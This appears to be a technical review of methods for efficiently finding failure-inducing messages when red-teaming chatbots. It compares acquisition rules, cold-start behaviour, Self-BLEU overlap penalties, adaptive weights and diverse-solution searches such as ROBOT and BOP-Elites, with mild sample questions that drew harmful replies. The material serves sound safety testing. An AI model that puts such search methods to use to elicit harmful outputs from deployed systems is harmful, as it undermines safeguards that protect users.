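| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement, reference 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.112 | C |
| Expected improvement, reference 0 | 0.400 | 0.253 | 0.268 | A |
| Probability of failure | over 0.999 | 0.579 | 0.412 | A |
| Upper confidence bound, multiplier 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A |
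| Upper confidence bound, multiplier 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C |
| Thompson sampling, chance of selection | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.23 | usually A |
| Pure uncertainty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | C |

The *probability of failure* is $\Phi(\mu/s)$, the chance that a message scores above 0. Like the formal problem, it treats all failures as equal, and it ignores what a result would reveal about other messages. The surrogate is usually confident about a message like A because the search has already found failures close to it, so this rule keeps choosing messages from the same neighbourhood unless something else prevents this. BRT has the same tendency with its reference of 0, and relies on the diversity penalty and varied batches to counteract it.

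The *upper confidence bound* is $\mu + \beta s$, a deliberately optimistic estimate of the score. The tester chooses the multiplier $\beta$, which determines the ranking in this example. All three candidates tie at $\beta = 0.75$. The order is A, B, C below that value and C, B, A above it. The rule also does not use the threshold between pass and fail, so moving the threshold would not change which message the search tests.

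*Thompson sampling* draws one plausible set of scores for the whole pool from the surrogate's predictions and tests the message with the highest drawn score. If the scores of the three candidates are independent, it picks A 54 per cent of the time. It has no multiplier to set, and repeating the draw is enough to produce a varied batch. However, a correct draw must account for the correlations between all the messages, which takes a lot of computation for a pool of a million. Like the upper confidence bound, the rule also favours the highest score, so it can choose C on a lucky draw of 1.4 over a message that is almost certain to cause a failure.

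*Pure uncertainty* tests the message with the largest standard deviation. With a fixed kernel, the standard deviations do not depend on the scores, so a tester could choose the whole sequence of messages before seeing any replies. This can suit someone who wants to cover the pool evenly, but it does not use the failures already found to look for more.

These rules lead to very different choices here because candidate A is a near-certain failure. In a pool where failures are rare, the search may go many rounds without a candidate like A, and under any of the rules it would then be choosing among messages whose outcomes are uncertain.

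### Active search

In active search, as in the formal problem for BRT, each hit counts once. Garnett and colleagues derive the ideal rule by working backwards from the last query. With one query left, the expected total is the number of hits so far plus the probability that the next input is a hit. The best choice is therefore the input most likely to be a hit, since no later query can use what this one reveals.

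With two queries left, the program updates its other predictions for each candidate, once as if the candidate had failed and once as if it had passed, and finds the best final query in each case. Each additional step of planning repeats this calculation for every candidate and outcome, so the work grows as $(2n)^\ell$ for a pool of $n$ inputs and $\ell$ steps. Planning three steps ahead in a pool of a million messages would require evaluating about $8 \times 10^{18}$ cases.

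*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) splits a candidate's value under this ideal rule into the hits expected immediately and the hits expected later, given what the result reveals. The second part rewards exploration to the extent that it leads to more hits within the budget. This reward shrinks to zero as the budget runs out, and the tester doesn't need to choose a multiplier like $\beta$.

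Garnett and colleagues prove that planning further ahead can beat planning over a shorter horizon by any factor. Their proof uses artificial groups of inputs in which all members share the same label. A program that plans two steps ahead scores a group of two targets the same as a group of two hundred, because it counts only what two queries could find. It therefore chooses small groups with slightly better odds of being targets over large ones.

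The gain was much smaller on real data. The task was to find the 2,198 papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference, in a network of 38,079 research papers. Each run started with one known NIPS paper and made 500 queries. Always testing the most likely candidate found 167 NIPS papers, averaged over ten runs. Planning two steps ahead raised this to 180, and three steps to 187. Random choice would find 29. Most of the benefit came from using a model at all, and two extra steps of planning added 12 per cent. This is reassuring for BRT, which plans only one step ahead.

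Planning was feasible in that experiment because the program could rule out most candidates. It calculated an upper limit on each candidate's value and discarded those that could not beat the current best. This cut the time for one decision with three steps of planning from an estimated 146 days to 15 seconds. The shortcut requires a model in which a miss never raises the probability of a hit elsewhere. The model in that experiment met this condition because it estimated each probability from the share of hits among an input's tested neighbours. A Gaussian process on graded scores does not meet it. For example, if the surrogate expected a score of −0.6 and the reply scores −0.1, the result is a miss but raises the predictions for similar messages.

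Later work looked for ways to account for the whole budget with less computation, and *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) describes an approximation that accounts for the number of remaining queries. One simple way to do this is to assume that the tester must choose all the remaining inputs at once after seeing the next result. The expected number of later hits is then the sum of the highest probabilities in the pool, one for each remaining query.

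Suppose one isolated message has a 0.5 chance of failing. Another has a 0.3 chance and a hundred close neighbours, each with a 0.19 chance. If this second message failed, each neighbour's chance would rise to 0.6, and if it passed, each would drop to 0.02. Every other message in the pool has a 0.1 chance. With one query left, the tester should send the isolated message. With ten left, starting with the isolated message leads to about 2.4 expected failures, and starting with the clustered one leads to about 2.8. Expected improvement would not capture this difference because it depends only on each message's own prediction.

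Budget-aware planning could help most near the start of a red-teaming run, when thousands of queries remain, but it would also tend to concentrate queries on large clusters of similar failures.

### Mapping the boundary between pass and fail

Level-set estimation instead aims to sort every input in the pool by whether it scores above a threshold. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos et al., 2013) gives the example of a mobile sensor that measures chlorophyll in a lake to find where algae have grown beyond a safe level. Each measurement takes time and battery power, so the sensor should avoid places where it is already clear whether the level is safe. For a language model, the threshold would be a failure score of 0, and the method would classify every message in the pool, including those the tester never sent.

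The algorithm gives each input a confidence interval from $\mu - \sqrt{\beta}\,s$ to $\mu + \sqrt{\beta}\,s$ and intersects it with the input's earlier intervals, so the range can only shrink. An input joins the upper set if its interval lies entirely above the threshold and the lower set if it lies entirely below. The rest stay undecided. A small tolerance $\epsilon$ relaxes both tests, which reduces the number of measurements needed. The algorithm then measures the undecided input with the greatest ambiguity and repeats the process until it has classified every input.

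Ambiguity is the smaller of the distances from the threshold up to the top of the interval and from the bottom of the interval up to the threshold. *Bayesian Quadrature Optimization for Probability Threshold Robustness Measure* (2020) gives the formula as $\min\{u-\alpha,\ \alpha-l\}$ for an interval $[l, u]$ and a threshold $\alpha$. If the program uses only the latest interval and sets $\sqrt{\beta}$ to 1.96, ambiguity becomes the *straddle* rule, an earlier heuristic by Brent Bryan and colleagues. For a threshold of 0, it equals $1.96s - |\mu|$.

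The straddle scores are −0.20 for A, 0.88 for B and 1.56 for C, so the program tests C. A's score is negative because its interval, from 0.20 to 0.60, lies wholly above 0, so the algorithm would classify A as a failure without sending it to the model. That is efficient for mapping where failures occur, but a red-teaming report needs the actual harmful reply, which the program can get only by testing A.

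According to *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (2019), Bryan and colleagues compared straddle with rules based on variance, classification probability and information gain, and straddle performed best. A common alternative is to test the input that the program is most likely to misclassify. *An $(\epsilon,\delta)$-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) applies this rule to a fixed pool of candidates and adds a criterion for when to stop. If the program classifies each candidate by the sign of its predicted score, the probability of error is 0.42 for B, 0.41 for C and practically zero for A, so this rule picks B, which none of the rules in the table put first.

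Unlike the straddle heuristic, the algorithm of Gotovos and colleagues is guaranteed, with high probability, to classify every input correctly for some threshold within $\epsilon$ of the true one. The guarantee assumes that the scores come from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and it requires very wide intervals. For a pool of a million inputs and a 5 per cent chance of error, their formula sets $\sqrt{\beta}$ at 5.9 for the first measurement and 8.6 by the 20,000th. With a small tolerance, even candidate A would stay undecided, although its predicted score is four standard deviations above 0.

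Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, note that such values are too conservative to work well in practice. They draw $\beta$ at random in each round from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta}$ averages about 1.25. This average does not grow with the pool size or the number of rounds, and the tester has nothing to adjust.

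The limit that Gotovos and colleagues prove on the number of measurements also helps little with text. For one standard kernel, the number of measurements $T$ must be large enough that $T/(\log T)^{d+2}$ exceeds a constant divided by $\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions and 20,000 measurements, the denominator is roughly $10^{767}$. The algorithm may still work well on embeddings, but only an experiment could show that.

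Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) propose a one-sided version that is closer to red teaming. Their method chooses the measurement expected to most enlarge the region above the threshold with high probability, and adds a variance term in case the model is wrong. It does not reward confirming that harmless inputs are harmless, so the program does not use queries to refine the lower set. The program would still treat A as settled and look for results that make other inputs equally certain.

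A map of the boundary could help a developer predict which untested messages are risky. Mapping it can also be an efficient way to find failures, because a message with a predicted score of 0 has an even chance of failing, about sixty times the base rate in the Bloom pool. Active search and level-set estimation differ mainly once the search has identified many untested messages that are almost certain to fail, which active search would send and level-set estimation would skip.

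### Choosing by uncertainty alone

Afkanpour and colleagues built ACE to score a model accurately on every part of a subject, including those where the model does well. One language model divides the subject into skills and writes questions for each. A Gaussian process then predicts the target model's average score on untested skills, and an acquisition function chooses the next skill to test.

One study compared two rules for choosing the next skill to test, using 78 mathematical skills and OpenAI's o3-mini as the target model. The first rule chose the skill for which the surrogate's prediction had the highest variance, and the second chose the skill whose result would most reduce the average variance over all the remaining skills. Each skill description was mapped to a point in two dimensions, and the surrogate started with results from two random skills. Half of the 78 skills were available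 for testing, and the other half was used to check the predictions. Both rules reduced the prediction error at similar rates, but the second reduced the surrogate's uncertainty faster. In 200 runs on an artificial wave-shaped function with 32 candidate points, the second rule reduced both error and uncertainty faster.

On a larger set of 433 skills and 11,800 questions, Afkanpour and colleagues report that ACE came within 0.01 of the accuracy of exhaustive testing while testing fewer than half of the skills. The measure was root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing fewer skills helps when each one takes many questions to assess. The comparison on the 78 skills was between two uncertainty rules, so it does not show how much either improves on choosing skills at random.

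An experiment by Garnett and colleagues shows why testing the input with the highest variance can be a poor choice. They scattered 250 points over a square and labelled those near the corners and the centre as targets. Uncertainty sampling mostly chose points in the corners, where variance was usually highest. A rule designed to estimate the share of targets avoided the corners because results there gave little information about the rest of the square. Active search mostly chose points in areas where it had already found targets. In a pool of messages, the equivalent of a corner might be a garbled sentence or a fragment in another language. Its variance is high because nothing resembles it, which also means that testing it does little to improve the surrogate's predictions for other messages.

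Neither of the ACE rules favours weak skills. Among the 78 skills, o3-mini got a full score on proof by induction and 0.17 on Stirling numbers of the second kind, a topic in counting. An uncertainty rule would not give the second skill priority for its low score. Afkanpour and colleagues note that an upper confidence bound may suit a tester looking for the skills at which a model excels. The same rule would favour weak skills if it were applied to failure scores.

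### Starting without a known failure

All these rules need a surrogate that has learned something from earlier results, but BRT starts with only 50 random inputs. If a share $p$ of the pool fails, the chance that this sample contains no failures is $(1-p)^{50}$. That chance is 67 per cent for the Bloom pool, 58 per cent for ConvAI2, 24 per cent for Empathetic Dialogues, 12 per cent for the OPT-66B questions and practically zero for Bot Adversarial Dialogue. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure in the Bloom pool would require about 373 random inputs, less than 2 per cent of a 20,000-query budget.

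This *cold start* is most serious when results are only pass or fail. The neighbour-based model of Garnett and colleagues gives an input with no tested neighbours a 0.1 probability of being a target. A single tested neighbour raises this to 0.55 if it is a target and lowers it to 0.05 if it is not. Until a target is found, the model can only direct the search away from inputs similar to those already tested. Their experiments avoided the problem by starting each run with a known target.

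Graded scores guide the search before it finds any failure. Suppose the best of the 50 replies scored −0.3, which BRT then uses as its reference. One candidate resembles the message that produced that reply and has a predicted score of −0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Another is unlike anything tested and has a predicted score of −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their expected improvements are 0.057 and 0.084, so the unfamiliar message ranks first, but the similar one has about two-thirds of its value. With a fixed reference of 0, the expected improvements would be 0.003 and 0.028, and the similar message would have only about a tenth of the other's value. The moving reference therefore encourages the search to keep testing messages similar to the highest-scoring ones until one crosses the threshold.

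This only works if near misses lead towards failures. A reply might score −0.2 because it mentions a sensitive subject reasonably, and its neighbours might score about the same. The search would use some queries there before the surrogate lowered its predictions and the uncertainty term directed it elsewhere. The estimates are also unreliable at this stage, since 50 results provide very little information about 768 length scales.

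The input score in the "+r" variants can help from the first round, because its relationship with the failure score is easier to learn than a pattern spread over hundreds of dimensions. With a sample of 50, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.14. That should be small enough to detect the correlation of 0.46 in the OPT-66B pool, but the correlation of 0.24 in the Bloom pool could easily be missed.

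A tester can also add failure cases that people have already found, perhaps in an earlier version of the same model. This gives the surrogate high scores to work from immediately. However, the early batches will cluster around these known failures, so it seems wise to keep a random sample as well.

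## Penalising resemblance to failures already found

Each failure raises the predicted score of every similar message, so a search that follows the predictions alone tends to keep choosing messages like the first failures it found. In the earlier example with a prior mean of −0.6, a score of 0.8 for one question about being invisible raised the prediction for a similar question to 0.66. If the pool contains a hundred questions this similar to the first, their predictions all rise to 0.66, while the prediction for a message with a correlation of 0.1 rises only to −0.46. The search then fills its next batches with invisibility questions, and if those fail too, it is unlikely to select other messages until the invisibility questions run out.

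Methods that train a model to write test inputs can also concentrate on similar inputs. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on image descriptions that had made Stable Diffusion produce unsafe images. Its new descriptions succeeded 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for random picks from the pool, but their word overlap was also higher, at 71.1 against 53.1 on a scale of 0 to 100. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a persistent trade-off in which methods that maximise toxicity tend to lose diversity, while methods that increase diversity often draw less toxic replies.

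BRT's main defence is to reduce the priority of messages that share wording with the failures it has already found.

### BLEU and Self-BLEU

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, calculates what share of a text's words and short word sequences also appear in one or more reference texts. Lee and colleagues counted single words and pairs of adjacent words. For example, "What would you do if you were invisible?" has nine words, counting the question mark, and eight pairs. Eight of the words and six of the pairs also appear in the reference "What would you do if you were rich?" The BLEU score is the geometric mean of the two shares, √(8/9 × 6/8) ≈ 0.82. BLEU also lowers the score of texts that are shorter than their references, but these two are the same length.

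Self-BLEU, which comes from the benchmarking platform *Texygen* (2018), applies this to a whole set. It compares each text with all the others and averages the results:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t \in V}\text{BLEU}\left(t,\ V\setminus\{t\}\right).$$

A set of identical texts scores 1, or 100 on the scale Lee and colleagues use. Even unrelated messages share common words, so real sets score well above zero. The failures that random selection found scored 51.6 in the Bloom pool and 34.6 in ConvAI2. The Bloom figure is probably higher because one prompt produced the whole pool, and many of its questions start similarly.

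Self-BLEU also rises with the size of the set, because a word pair counts as a match if it appears in any of the references, and a larger set has more of them. The formal problem therefore uses the average over random subsets of a fixed size $k$:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}^{(k)}(V) = \mathbb{E}_{W}\left[\text{Self-BLEU}(W)\right], \qquad W \subset V,\ |W| = k.$$

Lee and colleagues estimate this average from 100 subsets of 100 failure cases each. Perez and colleagues had measured a single subset, which gives the same answer on average but with more noise.

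Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. In *Texygen*, the text generator SeqGAN scores 0.95 when the measure uses sequences of up to two words and 0.49 when it uses sequences of up to five. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) says it is unclear how many sentences *Texygen* used for its scores. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) reports a fault in the official code, which kept the reference texts from the first evaluation and compared all later outputs with them. Once the code used current references, every model scored 1, as expected if each text remained among its own references. Comparisons within the BRT experiments avoid these problems because Lee and colleagues measured every method the same way.

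### Subtracting the overlap

The formal problem puts a limit on the overlap of the final set, but the search has to choose messages one batch at a time. Lee and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a deduction from each candidate's score. After $n$ tests, the program looks for the message $u$ with the highest value of

$$L(u) = f(u) - \lambda\, g_n(u), \qquad g_n(u) = \text{Self-BLEU}^{(k)}\left(\{u\}\cup T_n^{+}\right),$$

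where $f(u)$ is the failure score, $T_n^{+}$ is the set of failure cases so far, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the price of overlap.

The program can't know $f(u)$ without querying the target model, but it can compute $g_n(u)$ from the texts alone. With $\mu(u)$ and $s^2(u)$ as the surrogate's predicted score and variance, it follows that

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[L(u)] &= \mathbb{E}[f(u)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[g_n(u)] = \mu(u) - \lambda\, g_n(u),\\
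\text{Var}[g_n(u)] &= 0,\\
\text{Var}[L(u)] &= \text{Var}[f(u)] = s^2(u).
\end{aligned}$$

The penalty lowers the predicted mean by a known amount and leaves the variance unchanged. Expected improvement then works as before, using the lower mean.

Fitting the Gaussian process to $f$ alone keeps the scores of earlier replies fixed as the search finds new failures. Penalised scores would change with each new failure. A message tested in the first round might have an overlap of 0.2 then and 0.6 a thousand rounds later, so its recorded penalised score would be out of date.

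The following example has two candidates, another question about invisibility and a question about revenge. The weight is 0.3 and the lowest overlap of any failure case so far is 0.2, so the reference value is −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06.

| | Invisibility question | Revenge question |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of failing | 95% | 88% |
| Overlap with failures so far | 0.8 | 0.2 |
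| Expected improvement without the penalty | 0.506 | 0.368 |
| Predicted score minus the penalty | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Expected improvement with the penalty | 0.342 | 0.368 |

Without the penalty, the program would test the invisibility question. The penalty puts the revenge question ahead, although the surrogate still gives the invisibility question the better chance of failing. The revenge question keeps the same expected improvement because its overlap equals that of the reference, so the two deductions cancel. In effect, the penalty adds $\lambda$ times a message's extra overlap to the score that the message has to beat. That score becomes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the invisibility question and stays at 0 for the revenge question. The order changes at a weight of 0.25, where the penalty for the extra overlap of 0.6 equals the 0.15 advantage in predicted score.

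The example measures overlap on a scale of 0 to 1. The paper reports its results on a scale of 0 to 100 but doesn't state which scale this term uses. It is probably 0 to 1, because BRT(s) starts with a weight of 0.3. On the larger scale, a 10-point difference in overlap would deduct 3 from a score that can vary by only 2. BRT(e) starts at 0.03, which would work on either scale. It's worth checking the released code before reusing these weights, because the wrong scale would make the penalty a hundred times too strong or too weak.

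The same method works for any other property that a program can compute from the message alone. Lee and colleagues tried it with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, as a rough test of fluency. They ran BRT(s) on the Empathetic Dialogues pool with the overlap weight fixed at 0.3 and added a small term for GPT-2 perplexity. A weight of 0.01 on this term lowered perplexity from 133 to 94 without reducing the hit rate or the variety. They divided perplexity by 300 before applying the weight, so a difference of 100 points changes a message's priority by only about 0.003. The term probably works by excluding a few badly garbled messages, whose perplexity can reach the thousands.

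### A cheaper measure of overlap

Computing $g_n(u)$ as written would be very slow. The running time of Self-BLEU grows with the square of the number of texts, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out. Even an estimate from 100 subsets of 100 texts takes 10,000 BLEU calculations for each candidate, or ten billion for a pool of a million. Lee and colleagues instead draw 500 of the failure cases found so far and compute a single BLEU score for each candidate, with those 500 as the references. They update these scores every ten rounds.

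This substitute also makes the penalty much more sensitive to individual messages, because it uses the candidate's own BLEU score, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The written formula adds the candidate to the whole set of failures. If there are already 2,000 failures, the candidate has a 5 per cent chance of being in a given subset of 100, and its own BLEU score makes up only a hundredth of that subset's average. Changing that score from 0 to 1 would therefore raise $g_n(u)$ directly by about 0.0005. With a weight of 0.3, this is far too little to affect the ranking.

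Fixing the number of references at 500 also prevents BLEU overlap from rising merely because the list is longer. If the list kept growing, almost every common word pair would eventually appear in it, and all candidates would have high overlap. According to *DiveR-CT*, a later method for diverse red teaming, a search rewarded for moving away from its past inputs has a similar problem and stagnates as the history grows.

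However, a sample of 500 misses many individual resemblances. Once the search has found 8,000 failures, each has a 6 per cent chance of being in the sample, so a near-copy of an isolated failure will usually escape the penalty for copying it. A group of fifty near-copies has a 96 per cent chance of having at least one member in the sample, so the penalty works much better against large clusters than against pairs. It also takes time to cover new clusters, because the program can send 100 messages between updates. Until the next update, only BRT's separate rule for building varied batches discourages repetition.

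### Adjusting the weight

The right weight depends on the pool, the target model and how far the search has progressed, so BRT adjusts it during the run. After each batch, it measures the overlap among all the failure cases found so far. If the overlap is above the limit $D$, BRT multiplies the weight by 1.01. If the overlap is more than 1 point below the limit, it divides the weight by 1.01. Otherwise, it leaves the weight unchanged.

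Doubling the weight takes about 70 rounds, or 700 queries. BRT(e) starts at a weight of 0.03 and would need 231 rounds to reach 0.3, the starting weight of BRT(s). That is more than a tenth of a full run, and nearly half of a run in the shorter experiments with a budget of 5,000 queries.

The final overlaps show how well the controller worked. Lee and colleagues set the limit for BRT(s) 0.1 points below the overlap of randomly chosen failures, and the limit for BRT(s+r) 0.1 points below the overlap of failures found by sending the messages with the highest input scores. The figures are for BlenderBot-3B and 20,000 queries.

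| Candidate pool | BRT(s): limit | BRT(s): final overlap | BRT(s+r): limit | BRT(s+r): final overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom zero-shot | 51.5 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| OPT-66B zero-shot | 47.2 | 44.3 | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| ConvAI2 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 38.3 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 37.1 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 42.0 | 40.7 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

All ten searches stayed within their overlap limits, and eight finished within about a point of them, as intended. On Real Toxicity Prompts, where Lee and colleagues simply chose a limit of 20, the final overlaps were between 19.6 and 19.7.

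BRT(s) on the OPT-66B pool is the clearest exception, finishing 2.9 points below its limit. The limit for BRT(s+r) on this pool was 4.9 points looser, because the messages with the highest input scores were repetitive. The rise in hit rate from 11.4 to 52.5 per cent therefore isn't a like-for-like comparison. Still, the stricter limit is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since BRT(s) could have accepted considerably more overlap without exceeding it.

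The controller reacts slowly to improvement because it measures all the failures together. Suppose the first 200 failures are 2 points above the limit and later ones, measured separately, are 2 points below it. If the overall figure behaves like a simple average, the search needs another 200 failures to reach the limit. At a hit rate of 10 per cent, that takes 200 rounds, during which the weight rises sevenfold even though the new failures were varied enough from the start. The search then loses more hits than necessary until the weight comes down again.

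There is some evidence from other problems that a fixed weight can do just as well as an adaptive one. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared the two on an artificial function with 200 dimensions and a route-planning task with 60. The adaptive version raised the penalty when few points in the latest batch met the constraints and lowered it otherwise. Over four runs of each task, the fixed weight did about as well or better, and it was clearly better on route planning. The paper attributes this to noisy early estimates, which made the adaptive weight fluctuate. BRT's early estimates are noisy too, because there may be only a handful of failures to measure. However, its steps are small enough that a hundred consecutive adjustments in the wrong direction would change the weight by a factor of only 2.7.

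A fixed weight is also easier to choose if a wide range of values gives similar results. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports such a range for a method that selects training prompts by difficulty and diversity. Very small weights led to redundant prompts and very large ones harmed training, but performance was fairly stable in between.

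Lee and colleagues compared their own controller with fixed weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. They used BRT(e+r) on the OPT-66B pool of 500,000 questions, with 20,000 queries per run. They set the controller limits of 40 and 43, well below the 47.3 for randomly chosen failures. It met both limits, with hit rates comparable to those of the fixed weights.

This suggests that the controller finds a suitable weight without improving the trade-off between hits and variety. It still needs far fewer queries than testing each weight separately. A tester who wants an overlap below 43 doesn't know in advance which weight will achieve it, and trying all eight would take 160,000 queries, whereas the controller needs one run of 20,000. However, the test covers only one pool and one variant of BRT, and its settings differed from those of the main experiments. The weight started at 1.0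 and changed by 3 per cent per round, so it could double in about 23 rounds. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the slower controller, starting from 0.03, adjusts quickly enough.

### The cost of the limit and its blind spots

When the penalty changes which message the program chooses, the new choice may be less likely to produce a failure. In the example above, the chance falls from 95 to 88 per cent, so the search would find about seven fewer failures per hundred such choices. The loss is greater when most of the remaining unfamiliar messages are harmless. It is smaller in the long run if the revenge question leads to a new group of failures, which the search might never have reached while it still had invisibility questions to send.

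The limits in the main experiments were mild. Randomly chosen failures are a fair sample of all the failures in the pool, so a search that found every failure in ConvAI2 would have an expected overlap of 34.6, just over its limit of 34.5. BRT(s) found about two-thirds of them, and to find that many, even an unpenalised search would have had to look well beyond its first few clusters. The limit matters more when the pool contains many more failures than the search can test, because the search could then use its whole budget on a few repetitive regions.

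A set of failures can meet the limit and still contain repetition, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose a search has found 2,000 failures with an overlap of 50, and 100 of them are then replaced by near-copies of one question. A random subset of 100 contains about five near-copies, each with a BLEU score near 100, so the average rises by only 2.5 points. If the other failures are varied enough, the set can still meet a limit of 50 with all 100 near-copies in it.

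Pairs are harder still to detect. If the 2,000 failures consist of 1,000 near-identical pairs, a given message has only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the same subset as its near-copy. The average again rises by about 2.5 points, although half the list is redundant. With 8,000 failures in 4,000 pairs, it rises by only 0.6 points, which is within the one-point margin where the controller leaves the weight unchanged. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions earlier reports that Self-BLEU is weak at detecting when a text generator has collapsed onto a few outputs.

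Lee et al., in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, found that other existing approaches also either produced only a few kinds of attack or failed to produce effective ones, even with explicit terms favouring novelty and diversity. A diversity term penalises repetition, but a near-copy with a high enough predicted score can still outrank a more original message. Preventing near-copies altogether would require a rule that rejects any new message that is too close to any failure already on the list.

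## Keeping failures apart by distance, category and batch

A minimum distance applies to every pair of failures, so it can exclude near-copies that a limit on average overlap might allow. *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization* (Maus, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a minimum distance to find backup solutions in case the best one later proves unusable, such as a molecule that works in the laboratory but is unsafe for patients.

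### A minimum distance between solutions

Their method is called ROBOT. The tester supplies the number of solutions wanted, $M$, a function $\delta$ that measures how different two solutions are, and a threshold $\tau$. ROBOT then looks for a ranked list in which

$$x_1^* = \arg\max_x f(x), \qquad x_i^* = \arg\max_x f(x) \ \ \text{subject to} \ \ \delta(x_i^*, x_j^*) \ge \tau \ \text{ for all } j < i.$$

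The first solution is the best overall, and each later solution is the best that lies at least $\tau$ from every earlier solution.

The program keeps one *trust region* for each place on the list. A trust region is a box around a good solution in which the program looks for new candidates. The box doubles in width after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures to improve, and the program restarts it elsewhere if it gets too small. In every round, the program rebuilds the list from all the results so far and centres each box on the solution in its place. It picks candidates from each box by Thompson sampling, using a single surrogate fitted to all the results. It then discards any candidate that is too close to one from a higher-ranked box, and tests the rest.

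For example, suppose the distance threshold is 0.4 and the list contains a question about being invisible (score 0.9), one about revenge (0.6) and one about money (0.5), all far enough apart. A paraphrase of the first question scores 0.85 but lies only 0.1 away from it, so it cannot join the list. Next, the program tests a question about robbing someone who wronged you, which scores 0.7 and lies 0.3 from both the revenge and the money questions. It takes second place, and those two drop out. The list has shrunk from three failures to two because the search found a worse reply. This suits someone who wants the highest scores, but not a tester who counts every score above 0 equally.

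The list that ROBOT returns always satisfies the distance rule, because the program checks the rule as it builds the list. Maus and colleagues also prove that the list converges to the ideal one as the number of tests grows without limit, under conditions that include a unique best solution for each place on the list. The proof does not show how good the list will be after 20,000 tests.

Their experiments covered simulated control problems, share portfolios and molecules, but no language models. On a task that involved steering a rover around obstacles using a plan of 60 numbers, ROBOT found three different routes without taking longer to find the best one. On two molecule design tasks, it outperformed all the other methods for lists of 5, 20, 50 and 100 molecules, and on one of those tasks, looking for 50 molecules barely delayed finding the best. It did less well when asked for 20 different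 policies for landing a spacecraft. Maus and colleagues report a threefold slowdown in one sentence and roughly six times as many evaluations in another, though either is much less than 20 separate searches would need. The variety was useful, because a majority vote of the 20 policies landed safely in all 200 unfamiliar environments, while policies from 20 ordinary searches sometimes crashed.

A red team could use the distance rule without the trust regions, since a program can rank every message in a fixed pool. The program would store each message's distance to the nearest known failure and update it after each batch, which takes at most ten comparisons per message. It should also skip messages that are too close to a known failure. ROBOT instead keeps testing near each solution to improve it, so its final solutions are well separated, but many of its tests may be close together.

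The threshold is harder to choose. Maus and colleagues recommend the lowest value that still gives meaningful variety. For the molecules, they first measured the similarity of random pairs, which averaged about 0.4, and then used maximum similarities of 0.4 and 0.53. A tester could do the same with random pairs of messages. If the threshold is too high, too few messages may satisfy it. With embeddings, a strict threshold would also exclude pairs like the earlier "bring" and "grab" questions, which are nearly identical but drew very different replies. Two messages can also be far apart and still expose the same fault.

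In *Trust Region-Based Bayesian Optimisation to Discover Diverse Solutions*, Perera, Neumann and Neumann (2025) question whether ROBOT should run all its trust regions at once. They use a single region and run it once for each solution wanted, and each run avoids the solutions found by earlier runs. A second version pauses the runs at intervals so that each can account for what the others have found.

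Both new versions were compared with ROBOT on 24 standard mathematical functions, with ten solutions sought each time. The limit in 20 dimensions was 3,000 evaluations, or 300 per solution. With a threshold of 1.0, the new versions did better than ROBOT on 22 of the 24 functions in both 10 and 20 dimensions. Interleaving the runs in five phases gave similar results to running them one after another, but 100 phases gave worse results because each phase had too few evaluations.

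These results conflict with those of Maus and colleagues, who found ROBOT better than a similar sequential method. A small budget does not fully explain the conflict, because the new methods still won on many functions with ten times as many evaluations. For the smaller threshold of 0.1, ROBOT's reported standard deviation is 0.00 on many functions, even though the results are meant to summarise 30 runs. Perhaps every run used the same random seed, and someone should repeat the comparison before relying on it. The new methods also relax the guarantee slightly, since a run that finds no solution beyond the threshold returns the most distant one it found.

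### One best find per category

Quality-diversity search replaces the distance threshold with a grid of categories. The tester chooses one or more *descriptors*, which are measurable properties of a solution, and divides each into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell, and the search keeps the best solution it finds in each one. If $e_r$ is the best find in cell $r$, the search tries to maximise the total

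$$\text{QD score} = \sum_r f(e_r).$$

The best-known algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites, picks solutions from the grid at random, varies and combines them, and tests the results. A new solution enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there. The method is simple and covers the grid well, but it takes a great many tests.

*BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of tests by fitting one Gaussian process to the scores and another to each descriptor. Descriptors need their own models when their values are known only after testing. For example, a program can work out a message's length or topic in advance, but not what kind of harm the reply will contain.

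If the surrogate predicts a descriptor value of $\hat b$ with a standard deviation of $s_b$, the probability that it falls between the limits $L$ and $U$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{U-\hat b}{s_b}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{L-\hat b}{s_b}\right).$$

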